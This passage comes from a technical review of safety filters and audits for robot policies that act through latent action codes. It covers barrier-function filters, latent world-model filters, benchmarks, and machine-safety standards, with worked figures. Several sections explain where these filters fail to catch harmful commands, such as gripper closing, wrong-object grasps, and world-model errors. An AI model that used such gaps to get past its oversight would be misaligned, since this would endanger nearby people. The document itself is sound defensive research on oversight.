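| R_fit | the rule that training produced |

Each loss is at least as large as the one above it. R_Z − R_full is the information gap, which neither a better rule nor more training can remove. R_D − R_Z is the loss added by limiting the type of rule, and R_fit − R_D is the loss added by imperfect training.

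With a finite set of feature patterns, the calculation is exact. The auditor groups together all the states that share a pattern, finds the choice with the lowest average loss in each group, and averages over the groups. Li and Shen give two requests that had the same policy text and the same features, with losses from human ratings:

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
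| Fabricate supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

With the full state, the controller assists with the meeting and declines the fabrication, for an average loss of 0.05. With only the features, it must treat both alike. Its best option is then to decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125, so the information gap is 0.2625. This pair was chosen after the data had been seen, to illustrate the problem.

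The main test used 96 situations from policy areas not used to choose the features. SmolLM2, a small model, wrote the responses, and two human raters scored them. Given two features and the full policy text, the best possible controller still had a loss 0.1166 higher than one with the full state. With a second, separately trained autoencoder, the gap was 0.1082. On an earlier sample of 80 situations, some from areas used to choose the features, the gaps were only about 0.035. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 with 16 features and no policy text, missing information added 0.060 to the loss, the limit on the type of rule added 0.047 and imperfect training added 0.022, so missing information accounted for a little under half of the excess.

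Li and Shen also calculated that three labels would have been enough to give every situation its best response. Two on/off features can represent four labels, so the features failed because they separated the wrong situations, not because there were too few of them. The same could easily be true of a codebook. Eight entries are plenty to separate "safe to close" from "unsafe to close", but training to predict the next frame does not specifically encourage that distinction.

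The audit of the invented robot determines whether to allow or block each code. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a harmful step and 1 for blocking a harmless one, and the policy uses code 2 for 800 steps.

| Code | Cost of allowing it | Cost of banning it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 960 |
| 2 | 400 | 796 |

The best rule that uses only the codes bans code 5 and allows code 2, for a total loss of 1,360. A rule that uses the full state blocks only the 44 harmful steps and has no loss, so the entire 1,360 comes from information missing from the codes. Adding the hand sensor as an input reduces the loss for code 5 to 222, from 22 needless blocks and 2 injuries. Banning code 5 is worthwhile only if an injury is worse than 24 lost grips, which it surely is.

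Conflicts are also easier to find when the only choices are to allow or block. Li and Shen prove that the smallest conflicting groups of states never contain more states than there are choices. With two choices, an auditor therefore only has to look for pairs of scenes with the same code, one where the robot should go ahead and one where it should stop. With three choices, checking pairs can miss a conflict, because every pair in a group of three states can share a best choice even when the whole group does not. Li and Shen show this with a constructed example, and a natural one they found didn't hold up when they retested it.

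The audit has limits for robots. With continuous codes, every scene may have its own vector, and a rule that memorises them all would show no gap but be useless in a new scene. The loss table also has to include what happens when the robot executes each code, which requires testing in a simulator or on a fenced-off arm. These tests can easily miss rare harm. Code 2 causes harm in 4 of 800 uses, so 100 test runs would show none about 61% of the time, and the audit would then record no loss from allowing code 2.

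## Safety filters on the robot's real commands

A safety filter checks each command from the action decoder just before it reaches the motors, and replaces any command that would lead to a forbidden state. Unlike a ban on a latent code, the filter does not depend on the code keeping its meaning. Most recent filters for robot arms use a control barrier function.

### How a barrier function limits speed

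An engineer first writes a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. For a gripper near a glass, h could be the gap between them minus a margin. The arm has to slow down before the gap closes, so the filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The gripper may approach quickly when h is large, but the permitted approach speed shrinks with the gap and is zero at h = 0. A robot that starts with h = h₀ and always meets this condition keeps h at or above h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

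The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the standard form:

u* = the command u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

If the policy's command meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that does.

Suppose the gripper is moving straight at the glass, h is 0.08 m and α is 2 per second. At speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.30 m/s, the filter slows the gripper to 0.16 m/s.

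| Gap h | Highest approach speed | Effect on a command of 0.30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s | none |
| 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s | none |
| 0.08 m | 0.16 m/s | slowed to 0.16 m/s |
| 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | slowed to 0.04 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | stopped |

If the policy keeps outputting 0.30 m/s, the filter slows the gripper so that the 8 cm gap shrinks to 1.1 cm after one second and 1.5 mm after two. The filter reduces only the motion towards the glass, so the arm can still slide past it. If the glass moves towards the gripper at 0.10 m/s, the gripper's speed limit at 8 cm drops from 0.16 to 0.06 m/s. If the glass moves at 0.25 m/s, the gripper has to back away at 0.09 m/s. The filter therefore needs the hazard's speed as well as its position.

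A larger α interferes less with the task but leaves a smaller margin for error. With α = 10, which two of the systems below use, the filter would not slow a 0.30 m/s command until the gap was 3 cm.

The condition can also come from data. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained a network on random movements to predict how a command a changes a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, which has to stay below a limit C. If g is the predicted effect of each part of the command, the nearest permitted command is

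a* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g))

This formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. In simulated tasks where an object had to stay inside a region, the learning agent broke no limits, even during training. The protection depends on how accurate the learned prediction is, whereas a distance-based barrier depends on knowing where things are.

### Which decoder errors a filter contains

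The filter uses the command, the robot's state and the positions of hazards, but not the latent code. The check is therefore the same whichever code produced the command, and does not change when someone refits the decoder or renumbers the codebook. Agarwal (2026) notes in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* that such a filter does not depend on the policy's internal design. None of the filters below was tested on a policy that acts through codes learned from video, so applying them to one is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

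A decoder might translate "left" as a movement to the right, or get the direction correct but triple the speed. If the movement would carry the gripper into the glass, the filter slows or diverts it. It does the same when two permitted codes add up to a forbidden movement. The filter does not correct the decoder's error, so the arm still goes the wrong way until it nears a hazard.

Safety filters miss some decoder errors. In the AEGIS filter, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*, a command sets how the hand moves, how it turns, and how far the gripper opens, but the barrier limits only the first two. If a refitted decoder closes the gripper whenever it turns the wrist, the filter lets the closing command through. Filters also miss errors that arise after the command has passed through them. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee, for example, holds only if the motors follow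 the commanded speeds closely enough.

### How often unfiltered policies break the rules

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how safely robot models behave in 75 simulated tasks. The tasks cover grasping, working beside a person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a hand that holds an object, and recognising harmful instructions. Touching a protected object or squeezing too hard ends the attempt as a failure, so a robot succeeds only if it finishes the task without breaking a rule.

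The researchers trained eight robot models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The best, π₀.₅, succeeded in 35.3% to 88.7% of attempts, depending on the type and difficulty of the task. UniVLA, which acts through latent action codes, succeeded in 10.7% to 46.7%, and OpenVLA, which has no such codes, in 0% to 22.0%. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show whether latent action codes affect a robot's safety.

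Training on safe demonstrations greatly reduced collisions. π₀.₅ collided in 75.7% of attempts with no training on the benchmark and in 60.3% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. After training on 500 safe demonstrations per task, it collided in 10.0% of attempts on the hardest tasks with a hand to avoid, which is still far too often near a person.

Cui and colleagues also propose a filter that corrects a whole sequence of commands at once. Robot models usually output several commands at a time, and the researchers argue that correcting each one separately makes the arm jerky. Their filter looks for the nearest smooth sequence in which, at every step,

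next h ≥ (1 − γ) × present h − ξ

With γ = 0.2 and a current gap h of 0.08 m, the next gap must be at least 0.064 m if ξ is zero. The term ξ lets the software break this limit for a penalty, so a solution always exists, but the limit is no longer strict. The evidence is one real scene, in which a robot moving a bowl knocked over a bottle without the filter and went around it with the filter. The paper gives no collision counts for this scene.

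Wilkinson and colleagues argue for checking individual commands, because a filter that acts only on whole sequences responds slowly when something enters the workspace. Their filter treats the policy's sequence as a path to follow and checks the motion 150 times a second. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) constrains whole sequences, but its tests take obstacle positions directly from the simulator, so they don't cover hazard detection.

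### Finding hazards and following them

AEGIS is the starting point for most of this work. A vision-language model identifies the object the robot is most likely to hit, a detector finds it in the camera images, and software wraps it in an ellipsoid. The barrier keeps that ellipsoid apart from another around the gripper. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their own benchmark of 32 scenes and 1,600 attempts. Collisions fell from 82.9% of attempts to 31.1%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked objects into its own path less often.

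The barrier provably keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle if one ellipsoid fully encloses the gripper and the other fully encloses the obstacle. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the system named the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. Other parts of the arm, which the barrier does not cover, also hit things.

AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once, at the start, so it fails when the hazard moves. KNOWS, the filter Park, Zhang and colleagues present in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), updates the hazards at every step. They found that one attention head (a small component that weights parts of the image) in π₀.₅ reliably picks out the object the robot is about to approach. KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle, or all objects if none clearly stands out.

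With moving obstacles, KNOWS collided in 26.9% of attempts on average, compared with 70.8% for a filter that received the obstacle's exact position only at the start. With still obstacles, KNOWS collided in 27.4% of attempts and that filter in 20.8%. KNOWS reads the target from the policy, which weakens oversight because a policy that heads for the wrong object also removes that object's protection. But if only the decoder is wrong, the attention head may still identify the right object, and the filter would protect whatever the arm was mistakenly approaching.

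Agarwal's filter covers more of the arm, with five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, but none on the elbow or upper arm. It follows a moving hazard by tracking points on the hazard in the camera image. In tests, a real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. They mark the occupied space on a three-dimensional grid and solve Poisson's equation to get a smooth function h that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. They then apply the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. Without the points on the held object, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3% of attempts.

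| Filter | What it guards | Collisions, without → with filter | Finished without collision, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | gripper | 76.3% → 26.9% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Agarwal's, moving and still hazards | gripper, wrist, forearm | 65.6% → 27.3% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| VLPSA, still obstacles | whole arm and held object | 76.9% → 8.8% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

The rows can't be used to rank the filters because the scenes and the definitions of a collision differ. Agarwal, for example, counts an attempt as a collision if the hazard moves by more than 1 mm. Still, all three filters prevented most collisions, though the robot finished the task without a collision only about half the time.

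When no permitted command exists, KNOWS stops the arm, while Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command and logs it. The log is useful after an accident, but a supervisor would usually want the arm to stop.

### When a safe robot gets stuck

The nearest permitted command often doesn't help the robot complete its task. Hu and colleagues saw the filter push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, and the policy then behaved erratically. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of attempts that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one.

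Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to guide the robot around the obstacle. When the planned path crosses the obstacle's ellipsoid, their software draws one route to the left and one to the right, each with points for entering, leaving and rejoining the original path. It scores the routes on clearance, progress, length and distance from the original plan. The optimisation also favours commands that follow the higher-scoring route, but every command must still satisfy the barrier condition.

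The method succeeded without a collision in 49.7% of attempts, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS. That is eight more out of 320, so the gain could easily be chance. The method gained most on tasks with varied target objects (55.0% vs. 41.3%) and did worse than AEGIS on tasks with varied goals (67.5% vs. 73.8%).

### A safe move with no safe way on

In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues argue more generally that a move can pass every check on the next step and still leave the policy with no safe way to finish. They call this a safe dead end. A barrier on the next command can't detect one, because the command itself breaks no rule.

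They start from all the futures the policy might produce, keep only those that complete the task safely, and work out which next move those futures favour. Leaving aside their extra terms for reward and cost, the result is

weight of move a = π(a) × Z(a)

where π(a) is the probability the policy gives to the move and Z(a) is the chance that the same policy then finishes safely. In an invented example, two moves both pass the barrier check:

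| Move | Policy's probability | Chance of then finishing safely | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Around the table | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

The policy assigns a higher probability to going straight ahead, but going around the table has more than twice the weight. If Z were zero for going straight ahead, that move would be a dead end for this policy, although a different controller might still find a way out.

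Calculating Z exactly would require simulating many futures at every step, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough approximation. VICS-G usually keeps the policy's choice. When the policy is about to repeat a move that failed or caused a collision, or when another check fails, VICS-G scores up to about a dozen alternatives. The score combines the policy's preference, the safety of the next step, and a term based on recent events that replaces the simulated futures.

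The researchers tested VICS-G on simulated household robots that search for, pick up and fetch objects. Across six combinations of task and policy, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate was never more than 2.5 percentage points below the unmodified policy's. A comparison method that scored only the next step reduced the safety cost much more, but partly by ending attempts early. In one fetching test, the unmodified policy had a safety cost of 15.1 and succeeded 48.8% of the time. The next-step method had a cost of 3.0 and succeeded 30.8% of the time, while VICS-G had a cost of 10.8 and succeeded 51.2% of the time.

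The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the argument about dead ends. When the researchers removed only the term that stands in for the future, average cost rose in four of the six settings. In one of the other two, the term had raised cost and cut success by 3 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from not repeating failed moves. Simulating a few futures at one early decision raised the share of attempts that finished with no safety cost from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more out of 172. VICS-G also reconsiders a dead end only when something triggers its check.

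The idea would also apply to a policy that chooses from a codebook, because such a policy also gives each option a probability. Z would then depend on the decoder as well as the policy, so it would need to be estimated again after every refit.

### What a filter lets through

A barrier filter needs an accurate map of the hazards. When Agarwal deliberately misplaced the ellipsoid marking the hazard by 25 mm, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 50 mm it kept 73%. When the hazard itself moved 50 mm and the map was not updated, the filter kept only 28%. In 6 of 624 attempts, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, which made the filter guard the wrong object.

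The filter also needs an up-to-date model of the robot's body and anything it is holding. Wilkinson and colleagues list objects slipping in the gripper as a remaining cause of collisions. A developer who moves the codes to another robot has to supply that robot's shape but can keep the same hazard map.

The forbidden set has to be a region of space, and the robot must be able to touch whatever it is supposed to pick up. On the real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues remove a box around the target from the map so that the gripper can reach it. The filter would probably not protect a person's finger inside that box. This is the closing-gripper case that a ban on codes handled badly, and the barrier doesn't solve it either.

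The filter also passes wrong actions that break no geometric rule. Cui and colleagues saw robot models make stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object when several looked alike. Spills and excessive force are also hard to express as distances. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports that tilts and forces made up most of the violations on the RoboCasa household benchmark.

### Machine-safety rules

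Rules for industrial robots set limits in physical quantities. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these robots, added material from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One way to comply is to keep the robot far enough from a person that it can stop in time. The usual assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so if the robot needs half a second to detect someone and stop, that person covers 0.8 m. The required distance must also allow for the robot's movement and measurement error.

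Another way is to limit the force and pressure of any contact. The 2016 specification limits steady force on a person's hand to 140 newtons, which the steel gripper that closed at 200 newtons would exceed.

The European Union adopted its Machinery Regulation in 2023, and it applies from January 2027. It mostly sets goals, such as preventing contact that could injure someone, and leaves most numerical requirements to technical standards.

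The speed and force a code produces depend on the decoder and the machine, so a list of approved codes can't show that a robot meets these limits. A barrier filter can enforce limits on speed and distance directly. None of the arm filters described here limits how hard the gripper squeezes, so the gripper's own hardware or a separate force controller has to enforce that limit.

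## Safety filters on predicted outcomes

A latent safety filter checks each action by predicting where it leads and measuring how close that outcome is to a failure. It learns this measure from labelled images, which is useful for hazards that nobody has a formula for, such as an open bag of sweets spilling. A barrier filter relies on a measure that an engineer can write down, such as the distance between a robot arm and a glass.

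The prediction comes from a world model, a network that encodes camera images as a latent state and predicts the next latent state from a proposed action. A latent state describes a situation, such as a bag hanging from the gripper, while a latent action describes a change between two situations, such as a lift. The filters below all take real motor commands rather than latent actions. In the formulas, s is a latent state and z, as before, is a latent action code.

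### From labelled images to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag cleanly, and in 150 it spilled sweets on the table. They then marked the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier, ℓ, to give those images negative scores and the rest positive scores.

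The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. But if the arm has just yanked the bag upwards, a spill may be unavoidable before any sweet has left the bag. The safety value V accounts for this:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the next state the world model predicts for action a, and E averages over its possible predictions. V appears on both sides, so the solution is a fixed point, a function that the right-hand side leaves unchanged. V(s) is the lowest score the robot will reach from s onwards if it always takes the best action. Suppose the bag scores 0.8 now, and the three available actions lead to states with values −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9. Then V is min(0.8, −0.5) = −0.5, so according to the world model the spill is now unavoidable.

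Nakamura and colleagues solved a discounted version by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the real arm didn't have to spill anything more:

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of E[V(s′)] }

A discount γ below 1 guarantees a single solution, but it also reduces the effect of distant failures on V. If ℓ is 1 in every safe state and −1 after a failure, a state that must end in failure k steps later has V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, V is negative when the failure is up to six steps away and positive when it is seven or more steps away, although the failure is certain in both cases.

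At run time, the world model predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. If V at that state is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, control passes to a fallback policy that has learned to choose the action with the highest V. In theory the threshold is zero, but the researchers used 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors and delays. In the example with γ = 0.9, the higher threshold extends the warning from six steps to nine.

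A simulated task shows the difference between ℓ and V. The arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recording, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. In 50 attempts, the filter cut topplings from 36% to 20% and raised safe lifts from 64% to 80%.

### Stopping a spill

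The same filter guarded a person and two learned policies. When the person gripped the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and prevented the spill. It slowed the person down when they swung the bag from side to side, and it did not intervene when they lifted the bag by its open end. These were demonstrations, with no counts reported.

The researchers trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, losing a single sweet in 3 of those 4. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

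The researchers also replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags the world model had not been trained on. The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder represented the bags similarly, while the world model had no data on how the stiffer ones move.

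A latent safety filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict, so the developer has to record some failures. The developer can easily spill sweets 150 times, but would need a simulator or a dummy hand to record that many crushed fingers.

### Rules given as a picture

This filter enforces one rule, fixed during training. In AnySafe, the user gives the rule as an image when the robot runs. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, encode the image as a state s_c and treat every sufficiently similar state as a failure:

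failure if similarity(p(s), p(s_c)) ≥ τ

The network p keeps the features that matter for the rule, such as where objects lie on a table. The researchers set τ using pairs of images that people would or would not count as the same failure, so that τ correctly identifies a chosen share of the matching pairs. That guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the value function built on it. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so the value function learns to handle many rules.

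In a simulated driving task, AnySafe separated safe from unsafe states almost as well as a filter trained for one fixed rule (F1 scores of 0.971 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect). Among starting positions from which the car could stay safe, AnySafe's fallback policy kept it safe in 92.4%, against 90.8% for the fixed filter. Without the network p, AnySafe classified 48% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8% with it.

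Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps on a real robot arm that pushed chocolates across a table towards forbidden areas. The chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. The method could help with oversight because a supervisor can use an image to specify an unwanted result without knowing which action causes it. However, they assume that the image comes from the world model's training data, so a picture of a new kind of accident may not work.

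### Filters that interrupt less

Nakamura and colleagues' filter switches abruptly from the policy to the fallback. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a small correction, as a geometric barrier function does. Their filter, LatentCBF, chooses the action a nearest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

Q(s, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(s, a_safe) − ε)

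Q(s, a) is the safety value after action a, a_safe is the fallback action, ε is a small margin, and α is a number below 1. The safety margin can therefore shrink only gradually.

The filter needs a value, V, that falls gradually as danger approaches, but a classifier's score jumps from safe to failed. The researchers proved that V's steepness is at most proportional to the score's, so they trained a smoother score from the same yes-or-no labels. They also trained Q on the policy's own actions, because a Q trained only on cautious actions is unreliable when it evaluates the policy's.

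In a simulated driving task, the average correction was 45% smaller than with switching, and no run ended in a collision with either method. They then ran 60 trials with each filter on the real bag of sweets:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoother score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

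With the switching filter, the arm stalled where it would otherwise have spilled, and it completed no extra lifts. LatentCBF guided many of the bad attempts to a safe grip. It stalled from only one of the three starting positions, in 60% of trials there, partly because its corrections pushed the arm into situations unfamiliar to the policy.

### Rules given in words

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) presents a filter that takes a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter learns its safety value from simulator runs, not from a world model's predictions, and its latent state comes from the internal activations of π₀.₅. The table gives results from camera images across 50 scenes per task.

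| Task | Rule followed, without → with filter | Task completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Move a block, avoid named objects | 24% → 54% | 100% → 40% |
| Wipe a table, avoid named objects | 16% → 28% | 62% → 6% |
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 0% → 80% | 0% → 52% |
| Stack four blocks in a given order | 0% → 64% | 0% → 0% |

For wiping, completion means the share of dirt removed. The filter followed the stacking rules much better than the avoidance rules, and avoiding objects greatly reduced the useful work done. Better vision alone would probably not fix the avoidance failures, because a version that received exact object positions still collided in 46% of the block-moving scenes, the same rate as the version that used images.

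The rule's wording affected behaviour. When the arm headed for an object named in the rule, it hit the object 26% of the time, compared with 74% for unnamed objects. For objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

Training also requires a way to detect when a rule has been broken. Tabbara and colleagues used exact positions from the simulator and tested eleven vision-language models as replacements. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of failures in still images, so a developer without a simulator would still need people to label failures.

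### Hazards the camera does not record

Some dangers don't show in a camera image until it is too late to avoid them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, first posted October 2025) tested a case in which the image doesn't show whether the situation is already unsafe. A robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

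In the other case, the failure is easy to see when it happens but hard to predict. A robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The world model trained on colour images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each case. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict thermal images from colour ones. The filter lifted the pan every time using only the colour camera, but it acted earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. For the rice, they lowered the level of predicted risk at which the robot stops. Spills from a full bottle fell to 14% with or without the touch sensor, but the robot completed only 18% of harmless pours from an empty bottle with the camera alone, compared with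 60% with the touch sensor.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a filter has to treat a safe and an unsafe state alike if they share one latent state. For robots, grip force is a likely example of the missing information, because a camera doesn't record it. Li and Shen's audit found the same kind of information gap in language models.

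### When the world model is wrong

A filter can also fail because its predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a simulated car's world model on normal ground, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing filters let the car crash. One of them looks for disagreement among several predictors, but the predictors agreed and were all wrong.

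Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras record a moment later:

e = ‖s_observed − s_predicted‖

The filter then uses the lowest value of V within a distance q of the next predicted state, where q grows with recent errors. When the car entered the slippery patch, e rose sharply and the filter steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they fed the world model delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier filter. The method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, and they offer no formal safety guarantee.

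### Checking a code before decoding it

In principle, such a filter could check a latent action, because the forward model, F, already predicts the result of a code:

allow code z in state s if V(F(s, z)) > ε

A supervisor would then not have to name or ban any code, since the rule concerns the outcome. A small codebook would also make the check quick. LatentCBF's world model took 41 milliseconds to predict the results of 10 candidate actions, and a robot that acts 15 times a second has 67 milliseconds per step. Predicting the results of Genie's eight codes would fit into that time if F were about as fast.

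The filter could miss unsafe actions because it would check the predicted outcome F(s, z), while the robot executes the decoded command d(z). Suppose F predicts that a code lifts the bag by 3 cm, which gives a safety value of 0.6. If a badly fitted decoder produces a command that lifts it by 9 cm, the true safety value might be −0.2, but the filter would let the code through. A filter placed after the decoder, with a world model trained on this robot's commands, would receive the 9 cm command and could stop it.

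Ki and colleagues saw such mismatches in their simulations. They could test each chosen code without disturbing the task because they saved the simulator's state beforehand and restored it afterwards. A developer with an accurate simulated copy of the scene could run the same test before the real robot moves. Without such a copy, Cao and Bansal's error signal would probably rise after a decoder error, but only once the wrong movement had begun.

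*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that a planner searching for actions with good predicted results tends to find ones whose results the model overestimates. A filter that searches the codebook for a permitted code to replace a blocked one could therefore pick a code that is safe only in the forward model's prediction.

A check on the code alone would also be hard to share between robots. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) points out that the same hand movement can be safe for one robot arm but make another's elbow hit something. Its filter takes each robot's shape and joint structure as input and outputs joint movements. After training on four two-armed robots, the filter reduced collisions on a fifth.

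No published experiment appears to have tested a safety filter that screens latent action codes before they are decoded. The closest work is a planner by Mohan and colleagues, which searches for codes by their predicted results. In a simulated test of placing an object, a learned decoder succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, more than the geometric conversion that the researchers preferred. But these trials measured success at the task, not whether the planner avoided hazards. *WAtcher* (2026) uses a robot model's own video predictor to check each candidate action before execution, but it doesn't test codes learned from unlabelled video.

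In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) suggest a safer role for predictions. A world model ranks candidate commands by predicted risk and progress, and a fixed check specific to each robot rejects any that break its limits, whatever their rank. In 600 simulated episodes, this raised task success by 7 points over the check alone, and the share of collisions that the system failed to predict fell from 21% to 14%. The same method could rank latent codes before decoding and check the decoded commands, so commands affected by decoder errors would still have to pass the check.
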